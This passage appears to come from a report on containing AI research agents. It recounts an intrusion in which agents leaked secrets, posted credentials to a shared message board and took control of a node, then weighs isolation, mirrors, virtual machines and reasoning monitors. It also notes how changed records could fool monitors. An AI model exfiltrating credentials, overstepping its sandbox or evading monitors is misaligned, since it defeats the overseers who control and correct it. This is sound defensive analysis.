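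Elastic also replayed the Hugging Face intrusion, using public reports and invented data. Its software connected the separate alerts into one chain of events. Because the data was invented, the exercise gives little evidence of how soon a real alert would have appeared or how many unrelated alerts would have surrounded it.

A replay is more informative if it compares the alarm with the stages of the attack. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something serious. Responders then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity, so a pause can come an hour after detection. On 11 July a Hugging Face worker returned its first secrets at 04:38, and the credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. A pause prompted by that disclosure could have come too late to keep the credentials from other agents. But the agents did not control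 a node until 19:53, more than 15 hours after the first disclosure, so stopping the runs within an hour would have prevented nearly all of the damage.

Staff have usually adjusted their monitors after studying an attack, so an operator can make the replay harder by changing the records, for example by removing the agents' written reasoning or changing the website they use for messages.

### Packages, data and speed

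Researchers reasonably object to these restrictions because they need packages, data and quick results. OpenAI had chosen its July arrangement to balance security and usefulness. A strict block on outbound access can also distort research, as it did for a few of the software fixes Amazon checked.

OpenAI's response to the intrusion also gives some idea of the expense and disruption of isolation. It paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, moved staff to security work and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It described the cost and delay as significant but gave no figures. The pause is an imperfect measure of the effects of isolation, because OpenAI was also responding to the abilities of Astra, its next model, and rebuilding systems already in use. A company that included these controls from the start would avoid much of the interruption.

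Tuttle replies to the objection that a sandbox can have the connections its task needs without having access to the whole internet. It might download packages during set-up, lose that access while the agent works, and then be allowed to send its results to one destination. A mirror could probably have supplied whatever Amazon's software fixes tried to download. OpenAI similarly lets some research use a service that provides its stored copies of web content, and decides case by case whether the service may also fetch live pages.

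This reply is weaker for research that depends on the live web. Having staff choose everything in advance restricts an agent that has to search current news, or a test like AISI's that measures how a model attacks a realistic network. Those runs need other safeguards, such as no shared services and no useful credentials, and someone ready to stop them. ControlPlane argues that a test with the safety filters off needs stronger containment, and that the company should budget for it before the test begins.

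Several of the controls are easy to put in place. An admission rule, a block on the metadata service and the removal of unnecessary permissions are mostly changes to settings, although staff have to find the legitimate programs that depend on the old settings. Decoy credentials are easy to create, and negative tests can run automatically. Giving someone the authority to stop a run takes only a decision by managers.

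Giving each run its own credentials and keeping signing keys in hardware take more work, because engineers must change the programs that use them. Most of the work in a package mirror is keeping it complete, especially at a company like DeepSeek, whose sandboxes use too many projects for staff to choose the packages by hand.

Virtual machines and monitoring are the most expensive measures at scale. A machine can hold fewer micro virtual machines than containers, and operators have to restart the hosts whenever a serious kernel flaw appears. A company that monitors a model's written reasoning has to run a second model over the first one's work, and OpenAI says it is spending significantly more computing power on this. A smaller organisation may have to reserve both measures for its riskiest work.
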